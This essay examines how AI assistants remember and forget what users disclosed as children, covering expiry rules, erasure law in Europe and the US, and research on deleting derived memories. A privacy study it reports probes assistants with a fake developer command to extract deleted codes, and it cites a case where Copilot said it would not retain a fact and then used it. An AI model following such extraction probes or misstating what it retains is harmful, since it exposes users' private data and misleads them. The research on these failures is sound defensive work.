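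**Gradual decay.** Memories fade unless something calls them up. Wanjun Zhong and colleagues built a well-known version, *MemoryBank* (2023), on the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in the nineteenth century. The retention of a memory is

*R* = *e*^(−*t*/*S*)

where *t* is the time since the software last recalled it and *S* is its strength. *S* starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to *S* and sets *t* back to zero, so a memory that comes up often fades more slowly.

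To compare the rules, suppose each applies to the same girl, who mentions the allergy and her uncle once each, at 14. She mentions skipping meals five times, the last at 15, and complains about her father 21 times, the last at 17. For the decay rule, assume that one unit of strength is worth 100 days and that the software deletes a memory when *R* falls below 5%, which happens when *t* reaches about 3*S*. These settings are invented, and a real company's would differ. The table gives her age when the last trace of each disclosure disappears.

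| Rule | Allergy | Skipped meals | Hatred of father | Abuse by uncle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion within 48 hours | 14 | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Two years after each remark | 16 | 17 | 19 | 16 |
| Everything at 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Gradual decay | 14 | 19 | 34 | 14 |
| California's law as enacted | No expiry | No expiry | No expiry | No expiry |

Decay gives the worst result here. It deletes the allergy and the accusation after about ten months but keeps the hatred of her father for 17 years after she last expressed it. Better settings would shorten all of these periods without changing their order, because the formula keeps repeated statements longer, and a girl of 15 repeats whatever is on her mind at that age. In systems that add a fixed list of memories to every conversation, each conversation could count as a recall, so nothing on the list would ever fade.

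A fixed period has the same fault, though it is milder. Deleting the disclosures at 18 at least treats them all alike, and she can benefit from them until then. But under any rule that deletes them, the assistant has no record of her allergy when she is 22.

### The case for forgetting by default

The best-known case for expiry dates is *Delete* (2009), in which the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that for most of history people forgot by default and remembered only with effort and expense. Cheap storage and search reversed this, so keeping everything now takes less work than deciding what to discard.

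Mayer-Schönberger thought this harmed people's judgment as well as their privacy. In one of his examples, a woman about to meet an old friend searches her email for the name of a café and finds years-old messages in which he treated her badly. She had forgotten the episode, and now her old anger gets in the way of a friendship that had recovered. In his view, forgetting lets people see others and themselves as they are now. Her case is very close to that of a woman who asks for help with a birthday toast and gets a draft shaped by what she wrote about her father at 14.

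Mayer-Schönberger's remedy was an expiry date on each piece of information, which the user would choose when saving it and could change later. He hoped that having to choose would make people think about how long something was worth keeping. But ChatGPT saves nearly all of its memories without being asked, so in practice the company would set the dates, using a blanket rule instead of each user's own choice.

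In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have what he called rights-in-trust. A child cannot exercise these rights yet, but adults can violate them by closing off options, such as a choice of career or religion, before she is old enough to choose. Feinberg was concerned with questions like how much schooling Amish parents must allow their children.

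Applied to memory, his argument would be that an adult normally decides for herself how much of her youth to carry into new situations. An assistant that already remembers her as hostile to her father and troubled about food has partly made that decision for her. This is a good reason for an assistant not to use childhood disclosures by default when answering an adult.

It is a weaker reason to delete them, because deletion also permanently closes an option. If the company erases the conversation about her uncle when she is 16 or 18, she can never choose to go back to it. What such a record might be worth to her as evidence is a separate question. I think Feinberg's reasoning ultimately favors keeping the record out of use until she is old enough to decide. Mayer-Schönberger's favors deletion more clearly, but mainly for things like the quarrel with her father, where the harm comes from a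 feeling that outlasts what caused it.

As a compromise, different kinds of disclosure could have different expiry dates, so that feelings expire quickly while allergies stay, but the software would have to sort them correctly. Dash and colleagues' labeling model often disagreed with people about what counted as personal data, and under an expiry rule a wrong label can permanently delete information. Letting the girl mark what she wants to keep would help with the allergy, but probably less with the uncle, since a frightened 14-year-old is unlikely to be thinking about what she may need at 22.

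### When a parent consents

California's law leaves the memory default to parents. If the girl's father links his account to hers and turns memory on, the assistant may build a record that includes what she says about him. He may do this to make the assistant a better tutor. She has no say in his choice, and the law does not require the company to ask her at 18, so she can begin adult life with a detailed record that he agreed to. If no parent account is linked, the company cannot change the default, even if she wants the assistant to have a long memory.

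Parents can also have the opposite power, to delete what a child has told an AI. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* gives the hypothetical case of a 16-year-old who has confided in an AI companion for years. A parent who thinks the child is addicted emails the platform and has the whole history deleted.

In both cases a parent makes a lasting decision about what a child told the assistant. The bill in Congress would partly reduce the problem, since a parent's consent could extend the assistant's use of a disclosure to 30 days at most. California's law puts no time limit on what a parent can allow.

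## Erasure on request under data protection law

A right of erasure lets the person decide whether a childhood disclosure is deleted, whereas an expiry rule deletes it even if they want it kept. At 22, the woman could keep the penicillin allergy on file and have the company erase what she said about her father. But she has to ask first, and to do that she has to remember or find out what the company still holds.

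European law gives the user a right to have what she told the assistant erased, and treats her age when she said it as a reason to grant the request. American federal law gives a similar right only to the parents of young children, and whether an adult has one depends mostly on the state she lives in.

### The grounds in Article 17

Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data only if it has a legal basis, such as the user's consent, a contract with her or its own legitimate interests. Article 17 requires the company to erase data about a person who asks, provided that at least one of six grounds applies:

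- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. It could argue that any memory might one day help the user, but the argument is weak once she has said she doesn't want the help.
- The company relied on her consent, she withdraws it, and no other legal basis remains.
- The company relied on its legitimate interests, she objects, and it has no overriding reason to continue.
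- The company processed the data unlawfully, for example by recording details of her health without the explicit consent that the GDPR usually requires.
- Another law obliges the company to erase the data.
- The company collected the data in connection with offering an online service to a child.

Sources differ on how much the ground about children adds to the right to erasure. The law firm Bird & Bird's guide *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing* concludes that it "seems to add nothing", because anyone can withdraw consent and then demand erasure. The European Commission's *What are my rights* gives the opposite impression, since it says without qualification that data provided in childhood "can be deleted at any time".

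The wording supports something in between. The ground makes her request simpler because she does not have to withdraw consent or show that the company no longer needs the data. But it refers to Article 8(1), on children's consent to online services, which applies only where the company relies on consent. A company that bases its memory feature on its contract with the user could argue that the ground does not cover it. If that argument succeeded, she would have to use another ground.

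Recital 65 is more useful to her. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, create no rights of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. This one describes erasure as particularly relevant to someone who consented as a child without fully understanding the risks, and says the person can still use the right as an adult. A 14-year-old may well know that an assistant saves her chats, but she can hardly foresee what increasingly capable models will infer from them over the next eight years.

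### When a company may refuse

Under Article 17(3), a company may refuse to erase data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair.

Most public debate about the "right to be forgotten" concerns freedom of expression, because the best-known cases involve news stories and search results. Only the user reads an assistant's memory store, so the company would struggle to argue that anyone's freedom of expression depends on keeping the entry "hates her father". The exceptions for legal duties and legal claims matter more here. A company could rely on them to keep the chat about her uncle if it was needed for a court case, and courts sometimes order companies to preserve chats.

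Bird & Bird note that the company must respond within a month, though it can extend the deadline in difficult cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* that a company that has passed the data on must also tell each recipient about the erasure. This could matter to someone whose assistant shares information with other apps.

### Notes the company wrote itself

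If a request removed only the woman's own words, the assistant would keep whatever it had concluded from them. Whether the right to erasure covers those conclusions depends on whether they count as her personal data. The EU's highest court has decided a fairly similar case.

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments about a person. It added that a candidate may be entitled to have both erased after a certain time. The case arose under the law that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR's definition of personal data is essentially the same. An assistant's note that a user "has a difficult relationship with food" is an assessment based on her words, much like an examiner's comment.

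A company that wanted to resist an erasure request could cite an earlier ruling by the same court, which held in 2014 that an official's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. That ruling seems a poor fit for a memory store, whose notes describe the user rather than apply legal rules to her. European data protection regulators also took the broader view in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, which apply the right of erasure to both the data used to build a profile and the profile itself.

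The ground for erasing children's data covers data that the company "collected", and an assistant does not exactly collect its own inferences. To have a derived memory erased, the woman would be safer objecting or withdrawing consent. Her request should also name the notes and summaries, since a company might otherwise erase only the chat.

Her father and uncle have rights too. In *Nowak* the court accepted that information about one person can also be about another, so "hates her father" is partly his data. He could in principle ask the company to erase it, but he would first have to know it exists. The GDPR lets a company withhold information whose release would harm someone else, which should make it hard for the uncle to learn of an accusation by asking for his data. There is little guidance on how a company should decide between a woman who wants to keep such a record and the man accused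 in it.

### Britain and France

The United Kingdom kept Article 17 and Recital 65 in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *How does the right to erasure apply to children* that companies should comply whenever they can when someone asks them to erase data she provided as a child, especially if she probably did not understand the implications at the time. Where freedom of expression weighs against erasure, the ICO expects her request to succeed more often than one about data she provided as an adult.

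According to the ICO, an adult can have data erased without involving the parent who originally consented. If a child is old enough to exercise her own rights, the company should not erase her data at a parent's request without considering what she wants. A 16-year-old in Britain therefore has some protection against a parent who wants her whole chat history erased, and she may ask for erasure herself without her parents knowing. The ICO says companies should decide disputes between children and parents case by case, based on the child's understanding and best interests.

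In 2016, France's parliament created a special erasure procedure for minors' data, which is now in Article 51 of the country's data protection act. On request, a company must erase as soon as possible any data it collected through an online service while the person was a minor. If the company refuses or doesn't answer within a month, the person can complain to the French regulator, the CNIL, which then has three weeks to decide. For an ordinary GDPR complaint, the regulator has no deadline for a decision and need only report on its progress within three months.

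The French rule depends on her age when the data was collected, so it clearly still applies once she is an adult, and it does not refer to Article 8(1). It is less clear how the rule applies to a memory that an assistant writes when she is 22 from a chat she had at 14. A complaint about ChatGPT may also take longer than the three weeks, because OpenAI serves EU users through an Irish company, and under the GDPR the Irish regulator normally leads on complaints that affect people in several countries.

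### California's eraser law

The best-known American law on this subject is California's Senate Bill 568, passed in 2013, which requires websites and apps to let minors remove what they have posted. Politicians and the press called it the "eraser" law, a name that suggests it would solve the woman's problem.

*Eraser Laws*, by the law firm Fenwick & West, applies California's eraser law to an invented graduate named Hector, who at 22 is about to apply for jobs and regrets the drinking photos he posted at 17. The firm thinks he is probably too late to have them removed, and observes that this defeats the law's purpose because minors would have to judge their own posts as adults would. *New California Regulation Regarding Minors Is Coming* (2014), by another firm, InfoLawGroup, also interprets the law as giving rights only to people under 18.

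*CA SB568* (2013), reproduced by LegiScan, requires a company to "permit a minor who is a registered user" to remove posts, and defines a minor as a person under 18 who lives in California. It does not extend this right to former minors, so an adult like Hector cannot use it to remove childhood posts.

It would not have helped the girl at 14 either. "Posted" content means content that at least one other user can access, which excludes a private conversation with an assistant. A company can also comply by hiding a post from other people while keeping it on its servers. Hiding the post solves most of Hector's problem, because he is worried about employers, but it would do nothing about a memory store that nobody else could see.

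### What COPPA gives parents

COPPA, the federal law on the privacy of children under 13, gives parents the right to have their child's data deleted. eCFR's *Right of parent to review personal information provided by a child*, as in force in July 2026, lets a parent direct the company to describe what it has collected, stop using that information or collecting more, and delete it. The company must give the parent a way to review anything it collected from the child. It may close the child's account if the parent has refused further use or ordered deletion.

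The rule gives the child no right to any of this, either as a child or as an adult. The FTC's guidance on access to children's data likewise covers only requests from parents. If the girl had first talked to an assistant at 11, her father could have read what she said about him and had it deleted, and COPPA would not have required the company to consult her. At 22, she still could not demand anything under COPPA. It is unclear whether her father could still demand deletion then, because the rule lets a parent act "at any time" but defines a child as someone under 13.

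COPPA limits how long companies may keep children's data. That limit could still lead a company to delete what she said at 11, but she cannot invoke it herself.

### Proposals for a clean start

The idea that people should be able to leave their online childhood behind is older than today's chatbots. In 2008 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain proposed "reputation bankruptcy", which would let people wipe parts of their online record and start again. Techdirt's *Every Time A State Tries To 'Protect The Children' Online* mentions that Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade, was interested in letting teenagers erase their past when they became adults. It describes California's eraser law as a failed first attempt at this.

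In Britain, the film director and peer Beeban Kidron launched the iRights campaign in 2015 with a list of five rights for people under 18, including a right to remove content they had created. The Conservative Party's 2017 election manifesto promised that people could require the major social media platforms to delete information held about them at the age of 18. The Data Protection Act 2018 did not create a separate right to do this. The government treated the GDPR's right of erasure as fulfilling its promise, so people can request erasure after they turn 18, but their data is not erased automatically. Kidron's work on the same legislation also led to a code of practice that requires online services to give children easy ways to exercise their data rights.

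The closest American proposal was the Clean Slate for Kids Online Act, which Senator Richard Durbin introduced in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. He argued, in remarks RiverBender published, that children don't fully understand what companies collect and should get a chance to have it deleted once they do. U.S. Congress' *Clean Slate for Kids Online Act of 2023* (2023) would have let anyone over 13 demand deletion of everything a company had collected "from or about" her before that age, even if a parent had consented. The company would have had to confirm the deletion in writing, and could have kept only what it needed for court proceedings, law enforcement or public safety investigations.

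The words "or about" would have made this a strong right to delete an assistant's own notes. When Durbin introduced the first version, The Washington Times (2018) reported that it would cover data that companies had themselves compiled about children. The definition of deletion was looser, requiring only that the company no longer keep the information in a form it could retrieve in the normal course of business. The company might therefore have been allowed to keep a copy that it could recover only with special effort.

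The bill had a more basic limit. It stopped at 13, so it would have covered what the girl said at 11 but none of the four disclosures she made at 14. Consumer groups called it a good first step and internet companies called it pointless, according to WISH-TV's *Bill would give kids a ‘clean slate’ online*. Congress never passed the bill. The 2018 version got no further than referral to a committee, and neither did the 2023 version, according to Congress Docket's *Clean Slate for Kids Online Act of 2023* (2023). The 2021 version lapsed when that Congress ended.

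Congress has since turned to a broader update of COPPA. Senator Markey told the Senate in March 2026 that his bill would create an "eraser" button for children, teenagers and their parents. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) defines a teen as someone aged 13 to 16. The House put its own version into a larger package, the KIDS Act, which it passed 267 to 117 in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act Section-by-Section*, the sponsors' summary from Rep. Guthrie's office, lists deletion rights for parents of children under 14 and for teenagers aged 14 to 17.

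Under the House version, the girl could have had her disclosures deleted at 14 without asking her father, which is an improvement on current federal law. But there is no deletion right for adults in the summary or in Markey's description. In August, Kimery reported in *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill* (2026) that a Senate committee had advanced its own measure, whose future was uncertain because of differences with the House.

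### How OpenAI weighs childhood

OpenAI does take childhood into account in a different kind of request, where someone asks it to stop ChatGPT from giving out their personal information in its answers. *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how to make this request. The information typically comes from the public internet, through training or a web search, and the person doesn't need an account.

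OpenAI balances privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers several factors, none of them decisive on its own: whether the person has a public role, whether the information is accurate, sensitive and still relevant, what harm it could do, and whether it concerns a crime or an allegation. Another factor is whether the person was a child when someone created or published the information, because information about young people "generally attracts stronger privacy interests".

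Suppose the girl had also written about her uncle on a public forum at 14, and ChatGPT now repeats what she wrote to people who ask about her. Her age, the sensitivity of the subject and the possible harm would all favor removal. If the uncle were a politician, OpenAI might see a public interest in keeping the information. She would have to give her reasons, prove her identity and provide links to the chats where the information appeared.

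None of these criteria concern a user's own saved memories, past chats or memory summary, which require much less balancing because nobody else is reading them. OpenAI's demand for proof of identity makes sense for requests from strangers but would be harder to defend for these records. The ICO considers it usually disproportionate to require identity documents from someone who did not have to show them when providing the data.

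### How many people ask

There seem to be no figures on how often adults ask companies to erase what they said as children, and there is little evidence on how often people use related rights. In June 2012, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that parents had apparently not used COPPA's deletion right very often in its first decade or so (openparliament.ca, 2012). The witness was relaying other people's findings and gave no numbers.

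Requests to remove search results are better documented. Theo Bertram and colleagues at Google reported in 2019 that Europeans had asked the company to delist 3.2 million web addresses over five years. One thousand requesters, many of them law firms and reputation management companies, accounted for 16% of the requests. People can find these search results by searching for their own names, but they can't see an old disclosure in an assistant's memory store until the assistant uses it, and sometimes not even then. Requests to erase such disclosures will probably be rarer, and their number will be a poor measure of how many people would want the disclosures erased.

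### What the woman can demand at 22

In the EU, the woman's best first step is to ask for a copy of her data, as the people in Dash and colleagues' study did. The copy may be incomplete, but it is a better guide than the memory summary.

She can then ask the company to erase particular chats and every note and summary based on them, mentioning in her request that she was 14 at the time. The request should succeed for what she said about skipping meals, which concerns her health, and about hating her father. She can leave the allergy out of her request. The company would also have to erase the conversation about her uncle unless it had a legal duty to keep it or needed it for a legal claim. If the company refused, she could complain to a regulator or go to court.

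In the United States, her best option is the California Consumer Privacy Act, a general privacy law that takes no account of childhood. It lets California residents of any age have a business delete personal information it collected from them, usually within 45 days and subject to listed exceptions. The law clearly covers her chats, but it is less certain whether it covers the assistant's notes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company's internal inferences about people are personal information they are entitled to see, but the deletion right extends only to what the business collected "from" the consumer.

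About twenty other states have similar laws. Some are worded more broadly. Virginia's, for example, covers data "provided by or obtained about" the person. In the remaining states she has only the deletion tools the company chooses to offer and its promises about them.

| Law | Can she use it at 22 for what she said at 14? | Does it reach the assistant's notes? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in the EU and the UK | Yes | Yes, very probably |
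| France's procedure for minors | Yes | Unclear |
| California's eraser law | No | No |
| COPPA | No | Unclear |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Yes | Unclear |
| Clean Slate bill of 2023, never enacted | No, only for what she said before 13 | Yes |

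## Deleting a disclosure from the memory store

If the woman asks a European company to erase what she said about skipping meals, the company must delete the chat and very probably every note based on it. To do that, it has to know which notes came from the chat, and few memory systems record this. In 2026, several research teams put invented facts into memory stores, deleted them in various ways and checked what was left. They found that deleting the original message often leaves its content elsewhere in the store.

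### One remark and its copies

The girl writes one evening at 14 that she has been skipping lunch. The company saves her message, and a typical memory system then makes further copies:

- The assistant writes a short fact, "Skips meals", and stores it as a separate memory.
- It summarizes the day's chats in a paragraph that mentions lunch somewhere between a history essay and a quarrel with a friend.
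- A week later it updates its profile of her from the week's summaries and adds "Has irregular eating habits", without looking at her message again.
- The software computes an embedding, the list of numbers it uses for search, for each of these texts and for the message itself.
- That night the company copies the whole store to a backup.

If she deletes her message a month later, everything else on this list can remain. The profile entry is the hardest to connect to the message, because it came from a summary and shares no words with the original. If the embeddings remain, an attacker can reconstruct much of the text from them. Even the message may not be entirely gone, because databases often leave deleted text in their files until something overwrites it.

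In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found leftovers of this kind in Mem0, one of the memory systems that increased sycophancy in Bensal and colleagues' tests. Ameur and colleagues sent Mem0 six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, such as a door code, and Mem0 wrote 11 memories. They then searched for each secret's topic and deleted every match, which is the method Mem0 provides. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files, because Mem0 keeps a history of each memory and its delete command writes the old text into that history.

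An assistant would not bring up a secret from such a file in conversation, but someone who stole or seized the server could still read it.

### When the summary survives

Summaries and facts are a more immediate problem, because the assistant keeps using them. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries and facts reveal something the user has deleted. The researchers hid random codes in long chat histories, introducing each as the user's private session token, and had the software reduce every session to its key personal facts. They then deleted the codes in different ways and tried to extract them by asking for them directly, asking what the assistant remembered, and issuing a fake developer command.

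Deleting only the original message had no effect. An assistant running on Google's Gemma 3 still revealed the code in 21% of cases, the same rate as when the researchers deleted nothing. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the rate was 22%. Both rates fell to zero once the researchers also edited the summaries, whether by rewriting them from the cleaned chat, cutting out the code or replacing it with a redaction mark.

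This is good news for a company that knows where its derived memories are and what to look for in them. Chen and colleagues knew both because they had planted the codes themselves. But a search for "skipping lunch" would not find a derived memory that reads "Has irregular eating habits". The deletion test also used only 50 chat histories and counted a leak only when the assistant repeated the code exactly.

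The figure of about 20% is probably too low for a childhood disclosure, since a meaningless code is of little use in a summary. Ameur and colleagues planted secrets that looked more like ordinary personal details, such as the door code of a new apartment and the building manager's name. In their largest test, the model copied the exact secret into its notes in 60 of 71 cases.

### Asking the assistant to forget

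Many people will tell the assistant to forget something. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 135 such requests in 50 invented conversations, using six memory systems as well as models that had the whole transcript in their input. To pass, an assistant had to stop giving out the fact, resist five kinds of attempt to extract it, keep unrelated facts and remain able to learn similar ones. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

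The standard is strict, because one wrong answer fails the whole request. On a simpler test, which checked only whether the assistant still gave the fact when asked, the best memory system had forgotten 41% of what it should have, and Mem0 never forgot more than 17%. In most systems the request had little or no effect, because the software had no way to act on it and stored it like any other message. Some systems deleted too much. With one model, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including the user's street address. Xie and colleagues tested only requests typed into a chat, so their results don't show how well delete buttons work.

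*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from commercial assistants. A user told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget it, but the fact came up again in the next exchange. Another user removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories. Copilot said it would not retain the fact, then referred to it because it was still in the chat history. A Gemini user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but Gemini's replies to other messages still showed where the user lived. These are single examples, and the companies may have changed their products since Ohrimenko reported the problem to them.

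Ohrimenko proposes DeLLM, a program that sits between the user and the model. For each new question, it selects up to five relevant past messages, puts them in the model's input and records which ones it used. The records form a graph in which an arrow runs from each message to every reply that drew on it. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM follows the arrows and deletes every reply they lead to, including replies based on other replies.

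In one test, 100 invented users each shared ten facts and then asked for one to be deleted. Models with ordinary memory could still answer a question about the deleted fact at least 96% of the time. With DeLLM, the rate fell to 2.5%, and the answers about other facts stayed correct.

Ohrimenko also tried the obvious alternative, deleting every message that resembled the request, on 20 of these users. To remove as much as DeLLM did, this method had to delete so many messages that accuracy on the facts users wanted to keep fell from 100% to about 26%.

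The tests used two small OpenAI models and mostly short, simple facts. DeLLM also misses links between the user's own messages. Someone who deletes "I live in Paris" may have mentioned on another day that she runs along the Seine, and DeLLM would not connect the two. The prototype did not keep running summaries like ChatGPT's, though Ohrimenko explains how it could rebuild a summary after a deletion. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question how reliably other research systems extend a deletion to memories derived from the deleted one.

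### Keys that follow the derivation

DeLLM must reach a copy to delete it, and a company often cannot edit its old backups. Linera, a system by Ameur and colleagues, makes the copies unreadable instead. It encrypts every memory, and the key to a note depends on the keys to everything the note came from.

Linera keeps a derivation graph. When the model writes a summary, Linera records as its parents everything in the model's input at that moment, meaning the new messages, any recent ones shown alongside them and any older memories that retrieval added. It then computes the summary's key from the parents' keys:

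*k* = *H*(*k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₘ, *r*)

Here *k*₁ to *k*ₘ are the keys of the *m* parents, *r* is a value specific to this summary, and *H* is a function that nobody can evaluate without all of its inputs. The keys of original messages come from a master secret.

To delete the girl's message about lunch, Linera alters the master secret so that it can no longer produce that message's key. Without that key, nobody can compute the key to the summary, and without the summary's key, nobody can compute the key to the profile entry. The company does not have to find the message, the summary or the profile entry. Copies in its backups also become unreadable, provided that no old copy of the master secret survives. Linera protects the embeddings in the same way. Because *r* also comes from the master secret, the company can delete a single bad note, such as "Hates her father", and anything derived from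 it, without deleting the chat.

Ameur and colleagues tested Linera by planting secrets in a public set of long conversations, having a model write notes on the conversations, and deleting the messages that contained the secrets. They then played an attacker with every file and all the current keys. The table shows how many secrets the attacker recovered, wholly or in part.

| Method of deletion | Small model, 35 secrets | Larger model, 71 secrets |
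|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| A separate key for each memory | 22 | 67 |
| Linera, with only the three most similar items as parents | 3 | 13 |
| Linera, with the model's whole input as parents | 0 | 0 |

Separate keys make deleted text that lingers in files unreadable, but the model's notes, which held most of the secrets, stay readable. The third row shows the results when Linera infers which items a note drew on. It is sometimes wrong, usually because the model has included a remark in a summary about something else.

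The secrets were artificial, and even the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, is small by current standards. Bigger models may copy secrets more or less often, which would change the first two rows but not the last. The last row depends on a mathematical proof and on Linera having recorded the model's full input. The proof does not cover model weights, copies that left the system before the deletion, or other messages in which the user said the same thing, so if the girl complained about her father 21 times, deleting one complaint leaves the other 20.

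### The price of deleting everything derived

Linera deletes every note that could contain the secret, including many that don't. When Ameur and colleagues added Linera to Mem0 and deleted the two messages with secrets, only one of the 11 notes remained. Mem0 gives its model the last ten messages whenever it writes a note, so nearly every later note had a deleted message among its sources.

How much a user loses depends on how many original messages lie behind each note. Call this number *f*, and let *p* be the share of her messages that she deletes, chosen at random. Each message escapes deletion with probability 1 − *p*, and a note survives only if all *f* of its messages escape. The probability that it survives is therefore close to

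(1 − *p*)^*f*

If she deletes 30% of her messages, a note written from four of them has a 24% chance (0.7^4) of surviving. A note written from 100 messages has almost no chance (0.7^100).

Real notes can easily depend on more than 100 messages. When Ameur and colleagues had the larger model summarize whole sessions with three older memories in its input each time, the average note depended on 181.5 messages. Deleting a random 1% of the messages then destroyed 73% of the notes. When the same model wrote each note from four messages and no older memories, the loss was only 3.8%. The formula had predicted 77.2% and 3.8%. The notes written from four messages also produced better answers, so a company would not have to accept a worse memory to honor deletion requests.

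### Deleting a childhood by date

A woman who wants her childhood removed deletes every message from before her 18th birthday, so the deleted messages are consecutive rather than randomly chosen.

Suppose her childhood messages again make up 30% of what she has told the assistant. If the assistant writes each note from four consecutive messages, all the notes from her childhood disappear and all the notes from her adult life stay, except perhaps one that includes messages from both before and after the birthday. About 70% of the notes survive, instead of 24%. The result is nearly the same if each note covers 100 messages.

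Deleting a user's childhood notes and every note that depends on them spares her later notes only if the assistant wrote those without older notes in its input. If it always retrieves some older notes, the first note it writes after she becomes an adult must draw on childhood notes, because there are no others. The second draws on either childhood notes or the first adult note, which already depends on them, and the same applies to every later note. The deletion would then erase the entire store, including a note from last week about her job.

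| How the assistant writes notes | Notes that survive if she deletes a random 30% of messages | Notes that survive if she deletes the earliest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 messages, without older notes | 24% | About 70% |
| From 100 messages, without older notes | Practically none | About 70% |
| Always with older notes in the input | Practically none | None |

Ameur and colleagues tested only random deletion, so the last column follows from Linera's rule and not from an experiment. The column also leaves out indirect dependence between notes. If the assistant uses an old note about her father in a reply when she is 20, and later writes a new note about that conversation, the new note depends on the old one even though the assistant looked nothing up while writing it.

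A company could avoid most of this by keeping childhood and adult notes separate from the start. If the assistant stopped using childhood notes when she turned 18, or recorded each time it used one, she could delete her childhood data at 22 and lose little else. Separating the notes afterwards is much harder. Asking the assistant in the chat to forget those years is also unlikely to work. Requests to forget a period, such as everything around June 2024, were among the hardest in Xie and colleagues' tests, and most memory systems forgot less than a third of what such requests covered.

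### What rebuilding restores

The model can replace the notes that Linera destroys, as long as the company still has the messages the user wanted to keep. It can reread those messages and write new notes that do not depend on anything the user deleted.

Ameur and colleagues tested how much rebuilding recovers by asking questions whose answers lay entirely in the surviving messages. They scored the replies by how many words they shared with the correct answer. When each note covered a whole session, deleting a random 10% of the messages lowered the score from 27.8 out of 100 to 2.0. Rebuilding raised it to 27.3 and took 27 minutes on one graphics processor for all ten conversations. When each note covered four messages, the score fell from 31.8 to 26.6, and rebuilding raised it to 31.9.

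Rebuilding would restore the note about the woman's job, but not the one about her penicillin allergy if she had mentioned the allergy only at 14 and had deleted everything from that time. It also requires the original chats, so a company that keeps only notes could not do it.

### Clues that never state the secret

Even a perfect derivation graph shows only what was derived from the deleted message. The girl may have told the assistant about her uncle once, and on other days asked whether she could stay with a friend whenever he visited, or how to tell a teacher about a problem at home. Deleting the disclosure leaves those messages in place because they were not derived from it, and together they suggest what she disclosed.

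Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied trails like this in *MEMCUT*. They designed 456 secrets and placed them in 15 invented conversations of nearly 3,000 messages each. In one, the user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. For each secret, the researchers added about eight ordinary messages that together imply it, though none states it.

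The researchers first deleted the message that disclosed the secret, along with everything derived from it. In a store that simply kept and searched individual messages, the assistant could then answer questions about just under 60% of the secrets, down from over 90%. But when the researchers gave the model all the surviving clues directly, it worked out between 85% and 99% of the secrets, depending on which of five memory designs and four models they used.

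The model then picked ten more messages to delete from 20 that a search had found, but between 39% and 76% of the secrets were still recoverable. Three well-chosen deletions would have been enough on average to prevent recovery, but the 20 candidates included only about half of the clues. In one setup, deleting all 20 removed about ten more irrelevant messages per secret and lowered the recovery rate only from 52% to 51%. Choosing ten from 60 candidates instead lowered it to 40%.

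These figures are for a hard case. Zhang and colleagues wrote the clues to be sufficient, and nobody knows how often real chat histories contain such clues. The highest rates also apply only when someone has already picked the right messages out of thousands. The assistant did much worse when it searched for them itself, although a later model with a better search could narrow that gap.

A girl's clues about her uncle mostly date from the same years as her disclosure, so deleting everything from those years removes most of the clues too, whereas deleting only the message with the disclosure leaves them in place. But if the whole period is deleted, she also loses everything harmless or useful from those years.

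### What ChatGPT asks of the user

ChatGPT's users have to do by hand most of the tracing that DeLLM and Linera do automatically. To remove something completely, according to OpenAI, the woman would have to take these steps:

1. Delete the saved memory and the chat in which she first shared the information.
2. Remove it from the memory summary and from any other saved memory or chat where it appears, including archived chats.
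3. Delete any file in her ChatGPT library that contains it. Deleting a chat does not delete files that ChatGPT saved separately.
4. Disconnect any app that contains it, such as Gmail. This stops future access but does not delete past chats that already used the app's content.

She also has to avoid a similar-looking control, "Don't mention this again", which deletes nothing at the source.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that a deleted chat disappears from the user's view at once and that OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, except for chats it must keep longer for security or legal reasons and chats it has already separated from the user's identity. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. In a passage about business accounts, OpenAI adds that backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 more days.

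These instructions are consistent with the research, but they are hard to follow. To remove every mention of the skipped meals, the woman would have to search eight years of conversations. As Ohrimenko points out, ChatGPT deletes whole chats rather than single messages, so she would also lose whatever else she discussed in them. If one of those chats was about penicillin, though, a saved memory of her allergy would remain after she deleted the chat.

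If she wants everything from her childhood removed, a better way may be to delete all her chats and saved memories from before she was 18, then choose "Delete and turn off memory", which deletes the remembered information shown in her summary. When she later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from the remaining chats. OpenAI does not describe this as a procedure, but it is roughly the rebuilding that Ameur and colleagues tested, and it should remove most of what ChatGPT derived from her childhood.

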